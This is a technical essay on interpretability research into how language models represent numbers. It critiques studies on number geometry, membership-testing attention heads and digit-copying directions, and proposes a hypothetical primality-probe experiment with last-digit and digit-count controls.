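Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with numbers. "Five" and "5" are different tokens for the same number. In Llama 3, the last token of 4072 is "2", which a first-layer head that matches tokens would find in {2, 3, 5, 7} even though 4072 is not in the set. If the prompt only names the set, such as the primes below ten, there may be no earlier matching token to find.

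Duplicate-token heads plausibly help a model check whether a number is in a list, but they are sufficient only when every number is a single token and appears nowhere in the prompt outside the list and the question. Mentioning the queried number elsewhere in the prompt, but not in the list, is a simple way to test whether a model relies on these heads.

### Sets known by name

For a named set, an attention head has to compare against a property already encoded in the number's activation. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for such properties in four models, including Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematical text. They put the numbers from 1 to 9, as digits and as words, into five sentences for each of several tasks. One sentence for quantity was "I have a total of 3 apples", one for evenness was "The set of odd numbers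 includes three", and one for primes was "Example of prime value is 5".

Three quarters of the way through the layers, the activations at the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another across tasks such as quantity, comparison and arithmetic. When one task's arrangement was rotated and scaled to fit another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. Most pairs of tasks used different directions in the activation space, but a linear mapping could usually align them. Sentences about odd numbers and primes aligned less well with the others.

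Hu and colleagues also compared the directions for magnitude, odd versus even, and prime versus composite in Qwen2.5-Math's activations. They found the magnitude direction by regression, and each of the other two by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The odd-even direction was at 88.8° to the magnitude direction, almost a right angle, and the prime-composite direction was at 68.8° to it. They conclude that the model encodes evenness independently of magnitude, while primality is partly tied to magnitude because composite numbers become more common as numbers grow.

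The angles may reflect the numbers from 1 to 9 more than they reflect the model. The odd numbers in this range average 5, and so do the even ones, so subtracting one group's average representation from the other's cancels any linear effect of size. In thousands of dimensions, whatever remains is likely to be nearly perpendicular to magnitude. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75. The difference between these groups therefore includes some magnitude, and would tilt away from the perpendicular even if the model did not represent primality.

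Another problem is that the sentences can name the property before the number. In "The set of odd numbers includes three", attention can carry "odd" into the activation at "three". If the even numbers appeared in matching sentences with "even", the two groups would separate because of those words, regardless of what the model knew about 3 or 4. The separation held for both digits and number words, which usually suggests that the model represents the property itself, but the same cue would have been present in both. Sentences that mention neither "odd" nor "even" would remove this cue.

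Even with neutral sentences, nine numbers could show very little. Hu and colleagues held none out, and in so many dimensions a direction can be fitted to separate any grouping of nine points. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis for all 126 ways of choosing four of the nine numbers. By chance, {2, 3, 5, 7} would separate more clearly than the other 125 sets only 0.8% of the time. Even that result would not identify primality as the reason, since the set is unusual in other ways, such as having only one even number. The 168 primes below 1,000 would be enough to fit a direction on some and test it on the rest.

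### The missing direct test

Searches of arXiv turned up no study that directly probes a language model's activations for whether an integer belongs to a given set, listed or arbitrary. For sets that follow a rule, the closest work is on remainders. Kadlčík and colleagues recover individual integers from their tokens' vectors, and a researcher can then check whether each integer is in a set, but the researcher has to supply that set.

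Filter heads could be used to test membership without fitting a probe. Sen Sharma and colleagues took a head's query for each of 16 classes, such as animals or vehicles, and assigned 238 objects to the class whose query best matched the object's key. They report strong accuracy without training on labelled examples. One could use the query from "Find the prime number" to score the keys of all the numbers up to 999 in the same way. Since the method fits no weights to the labels, it could not succeed by memorising which numbers are prime.

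For listed sets, an intervention would be more informative than a probe. While the model processes "Does the set {2, 3, 5, 7} include 5?", a researcher could replace the query at the last 5 with the query from a prompt that asks about 8. If these heads test membership, the answer should change to "no". Replacing the key of the 5 in the list with the key of an 8 should have the same effect, while changing the key of the 2 should not affect the answer. If the model relied on a single vector for the whole set, formed before these heads act, changing one element's key would make little difference.

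## Easy tasks as controls in larger experiments

Suppose a researcher replaces the query for 5 with the query for 8 in some attention heads, and the model still answers that the set includes 5. The heads may play no part in testing membership, or the change may have been too weak to alter any answer. Testing the same model on an easier task can often distinguish between these explanations. Researchers use easy tasks in four ways: to show that a method can detect an effect, to keep the answers the same while removing the computation, to keep the inputs the same while changing the question, and to hold a cue such as digit count fixed.

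### Checking that the method can find an effect

A positive control is a case where the researcher has good reason to expect an effect. If the method misses that effect, a negative result in the main experiment means little. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* needs such controls because some of its main results are negative. For example, changing the count that a probe could read at the prompt's last token almost never changed the model's answer. When the researchers instead replaced that token's whole final-layer activation with one from a prompt with a different count, the model began its answer with the other prompt's first answer token, even when they restored the original readable count.

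That control was almost certain to succeed, because the output layer computes the next token from this activation alone. Its success confirms that the intervention ran correctly, but not that a change as small as those in the failed interventions could have had an effect. Shifting the count at every item position is a better positive control, because that change was also small and it changed the answers of three of the six models.

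Another negative result was that written reasoning left the median counting capacity unchanged. Poor reasoning about long inputs is an unlikely explanation, given the models' results on object tracking. In that task, a model reads a series of swaps among four objects and reports where they end up. Turning reasoning on raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Three models also followed pointer chains, in which each entry gives the location of the next, at loads up to several times their counting capacities. They did equally well on streams of updates to a value and on a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states by fixed rules.

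Digit count can be too easy to be a useful positive control if the prompt gives away the answer. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small networks on up to sixteen integer tasks, including addition, greatest common divisor, evenness and the number of decimal digits. They used digit count as a training task, not as a control. Their prompts have a size field that already contains the digit count, so a correct answer shows only that the network can copy the field. Without the field, the task would be slightly harder. They write numbers in base 100, so 247 and 2,470 both become two number tokens (02 47 and 24 70), and the network would have to detect that the first token of 247 is below ten.

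### Same answers, no computation

Just before a model writes the answer to 17 + 35, its activation could represent the sum, 52, or only the digit 5 that it is about to write. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond the Readout* using a task with the same answers but no arithmetic, with prompts of the form "Repeat this number: 43 =".

In their main experiment, they gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, shown as text or as an image. At layer 43 of 48, they looked for 22 directions in the activations that control the answer. To test these directions, they replaced one problem's coordinates along all 22 with another problem's, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of trials, depending on the operation and the format.

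When Juan and colleagues applied the directions from text addition to prompts such as "Repeat this number: 7 =", the model's predicted digit switched to the other prompt's digit in 49% of trials, and never with random directions. Some of the directions that seemed to carry the result of an addition therefore control which digit the model writes, whatever the digit's source. Success fell to 1.5% when the model wrote freely and all eight output tokens had to be right. Text after the digit may account for part of that drop, because the model repeated every number from 0 to 99 correctly when only the length of the answer was scored.

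They then split the 22 directions into nine that the output layer can use to distinguish digits and thirteen that it can't read. The thirteen hidden directions still identified the number and also affected the second digit of the answer. When two results shared their first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping only the hidden directions left the 5 in place and made the other result's second digit the most likely one in 77.6% of cases.

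The repeat task helps test whether these hidden directions specifically represent the result of a calculation. If they did, activations from repeat prompts should not match those from arithmetic. Juan and colleagues compared the two using one randomly chosen expression for each result, so that arithmetic wouldn't benefit from averaging over many expressions, and repeated the draw 200 times. After alignment on some of the numbers, the repeat activations identified the right arithmetic result for other numbers 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% when one kind of arithmetic was aligned with another. When the distances between numbers were compared without alignment, the correlation was higher between two kinds of arithmetic (0.633) than between repeating and arithmetic (0.518).

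The hidden directions therefore seem to hold the number that the model is about to write, whether it calculated or copied that number, and Juan and colleagues describe them in these broader terms. However, 43 is both the input and the answer in a repeat prompt, so the match with arithmetic could instead come from a number the model has just read. A prompt that contains 43 but asks for a different number would distinguish between these explanations.

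*A minimal probe* reached a similar conclusion about counting. The researchers found directions in late layers that carried the count to the output. Swapping these directions changed the answer, and removing them destroyed it. But the same directions became active at nearly the same depth when the model copied or retrieved an integer from the prompt. They are a general channel for writing numbers, so studying them reveals little about how a model counts.

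Removing the computation can also separate the effect of extra work from the effect of a longer prompt. The same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash count items while handling a second task placed before the list. Two controls of matched length, a reading question and a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, left counting capacity at 90% to 103% of its normal value. A pointer chain lowered it to 67% in Claude, and applying a rule to a grid lowered it to 81% in Gemini. The data can't distinguish Gemini's drop from the drop to 91% under a control of matched length, although it does differ from normal counting (p = 0.03). Applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to lower capacity by 36% and 28% in single runs, but over five runs it did no more harm than the controls.

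Yes-or-no tasks such as set membership have another problem, because a direction that changes the answer may represent only the choice between two words. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) faced this problem in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, where they looked for directions that models need to judge whether an argument is valid. The models had to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Removing two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy to about chance, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions with the same two labels was largely unaffected. If the directions encoded only the choice between 1 and 2, accuracy on those questions should have fallen too. Kean and Boix-Adsera also relabelled the options of the knowledge questions as A and B, which changed the unmodified models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the two versions are a fair comparison. For membership, the equivalent would be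 to apply the same intervention to "Is 5 odd?", which also takes a yes-or-no answer.

### Same input, different question

A model that miscounts a row of items may have misread the row. To check this, *A minimal probe* asked two models to copy the row instead of counting it. Both copied rows of up to a few hundred items exactly, but on longer rows they made the same kinds of errors as in counting. The copying limit was higher than the counting limit, so at lengths between the two, the models could reproduce the row but not report how many items it had.

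Copying a row of identical items may involve some of the counting that the control is meant to exclude, although the researchers describe the task as having none. The model still has to stop after the right number of copies, so failure to copy a long row doesn't show that it misread the row. Using a number with varied digits would avoid much of this problem. A model that can repeat 40718265 exactly but says it has 7 digits has probably read the digits correctly.

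The object-tracking task is a stronger example. In Gemma 4 26B, the researchers replaced the activations at the last swap with those from another history, leaving the text unchanged. The reported locations moved towards the other history's outcome in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham change. The intervention could have worked by disrupting how the model read the text, so they asked easier questions about the same altered histories. The two histories differed in one swap, and the model still reported that swap as the text gave it in all 48 histories. It also gave the right location for an object that had not moved in at least 45 of them. When the prompt supplied the locations, it answered 36 to 44 of 48 questions correctly. The intervention therefore changed what the model tracked but left its ability to read and report mostly intact.

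The same approach would suit the membership intervention on {2, 3, 5, 7}. After changing the key of the 5, a researcher could ask for the third number in the list. If the model still answers "5" but also answers that 5 is not in the set, the change has affected the comparison but not how the model reads the list.

### Numbers of equal length

Comparing 98 with 1,204 requires only recognizing which number has more digits. Statistical adjustment can reduce the influence of digit count after an experiment, but comparing only numbers of the same length is simpler.

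Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a small network only on artificial sequences. The network had never seen text or numerals, so it had to learn each task from solved examples in the prompt. In the addition task, a line such as "240+380,570=1" gives two addends, a third number, and a label that is 1 if the sum exceeds the third number. The third number is always larger than either addend, so comparing it with only one of them gives no useful information. The sum and the third number also have the same digit count, as 620 and 570 do, so the network can't succeed just by estimating the length of the sum.

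Accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the ratio of the sum to the third number approached 1 (chance was 50%). In a simpler task, the network named the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when the ratio was 14 to 15. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare this pattern to people's approximate sense of quantity.

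Matching numbers on digit count leaves the first digit as a cue, and that cue could explain this pattern. If one three-digit number is half another, their first digits differ, so comparing them always gives the right answer. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ in only about 35% of pairs, if the numbers are spread evenly. A network that compared first digits and guessed when they matched would be right 68% of the time, the same as the reported accuracy. Adding the leading digits of the addends could produce a similar decline in the sum task. A test for a sense of magnitude would have to match the first digit as well, with pairs such as 512 and 574.

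### A hypothetical test for primality

A literature search found no published study that uses digit count and set membership together as controls. The following hypothetical experiment tests whether a model represents primality for numbers below 1,000, with digit count as the positive control and membership in a random set as the negative control.

The researcher takes Llama 3's activations for the numbers from 0 to 999 and trains a linear probe to separate the 168 primes from the rest. The probe is trained on 800 numbers and tested on the other 200. This is repeated five times with different splits, so that every number is tested once. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on primes and on non-primes, so a probe that always outputs "not prime" gets 50%.

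For the positive control, the same kind of probe predicts whether a number has fewer than three digits. One- and two-digit numbers are grouped together because there are too few one-digit numbers to form a separate class. For the negative control, the probe tries to identify 168 integers drawn at random. Its score on held-out numbers should be within about four percentage points of 50%, however well it memorises its training data.

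| Fewer than three digits | Random set | Primes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | The experiment can't detect even an easy property |
| High | About 50% | About 50% | Primality is absent, or too weak or nonlinear for this probe |
| Any score | Well above 50% | Any score | Information about the test labels has leaked into training |
| About 50% | About 50% | High | The probe works, but digit count was a poor choice of positive control |
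| High | About 50% | About 85% | The probe uses the last digit |
| High | About 50% | About 93% | The probe uses the last digit and divisibility by 3 |

A high score on digit count is only limited evidence that the probe could detect primality, because a single threshold on magnitude is enough for digit count but not for primality. The remainder after division by 3 would be a harder positive control. To measure how weak a signal the probe can detect, the researcher could also add a small fixed vector to the activations of a random set of 168 numbers and increase the vector's length until the probe detects the set.

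The fifth row of the table is the most likely to mislead. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Four hundred numbers below 1,000 end in one of these digits, and 166 of them are prime. A probe that labels all 400 as prime therefore finds 166 of the 168 primes and correctly rejects 598 of the 832 other numbers, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. The random set is the same size as the set of primes, but its members can end in any digit, so the last digit doesn't help a probe identify them. The probe would score 35 points higher on primes than on this negative control without detecting primality.

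Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave the artificial-sequence network a row of symbols that marked each successive integer as prime or not prime. After a million symbols, its prediction loss was 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that used only the frequency of primes at that point in the sequence. Adding just the last-digit rule to that predictor would lower its loss to about 0.27 bits, so a pattern that repeats every ten positions is enough to explain the network's result.

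A better negative control shuffles the labels "prime" and "not prime" among numbers with the same last digit and the same digit count. For example, 40 of the 90 three-digit numbers ending in 7 are prime, so every shuffled set also contains 40 of those 90. Keeping digit count fixed matters because 25 of the 168 primes below 1,000 are below 100, while a random set of 168 numbers would have about 17 in that range. A probe that uses the last digit should score about 85% on the shuffled sets too. The researcher could create 99 shuffled sets and check whether the probe scores higher on the real primes than on every shuffled set, which would happen by chance 1% of the time.

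Even that result could come from divisibility by 3, which *Convergent Evolution* found to be almost perfectly decodable in Llama 3 8B. Divisibility by 3 and the last digit together give a balanced accuracy of 93%, and adding divisibility by 7 gives 95%. Enough of these cues would determine primality, because a number from 2 to 999 is prime exactly when no smaller prime up to 31 divides it. But a linear probe can combine separate divisibility signals even if the model never does.

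The most informative test numbers are the 266 below 1,000 that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. These are 165 primes, 100 composites such as 49, 77 and 91, and the number 1. Within this group, the last digit and divisibility by 3 no longer help identify primes, and a threshold on size would give a balanced accuracy of only about 57%. Probes on Llama 3 8B could not recover the remainder after division by 7. If a primality probe on that model scored well above 57% on held-out numbers from this group, the most likely explanation would be that the model had learned from its training text which numbers are prime.
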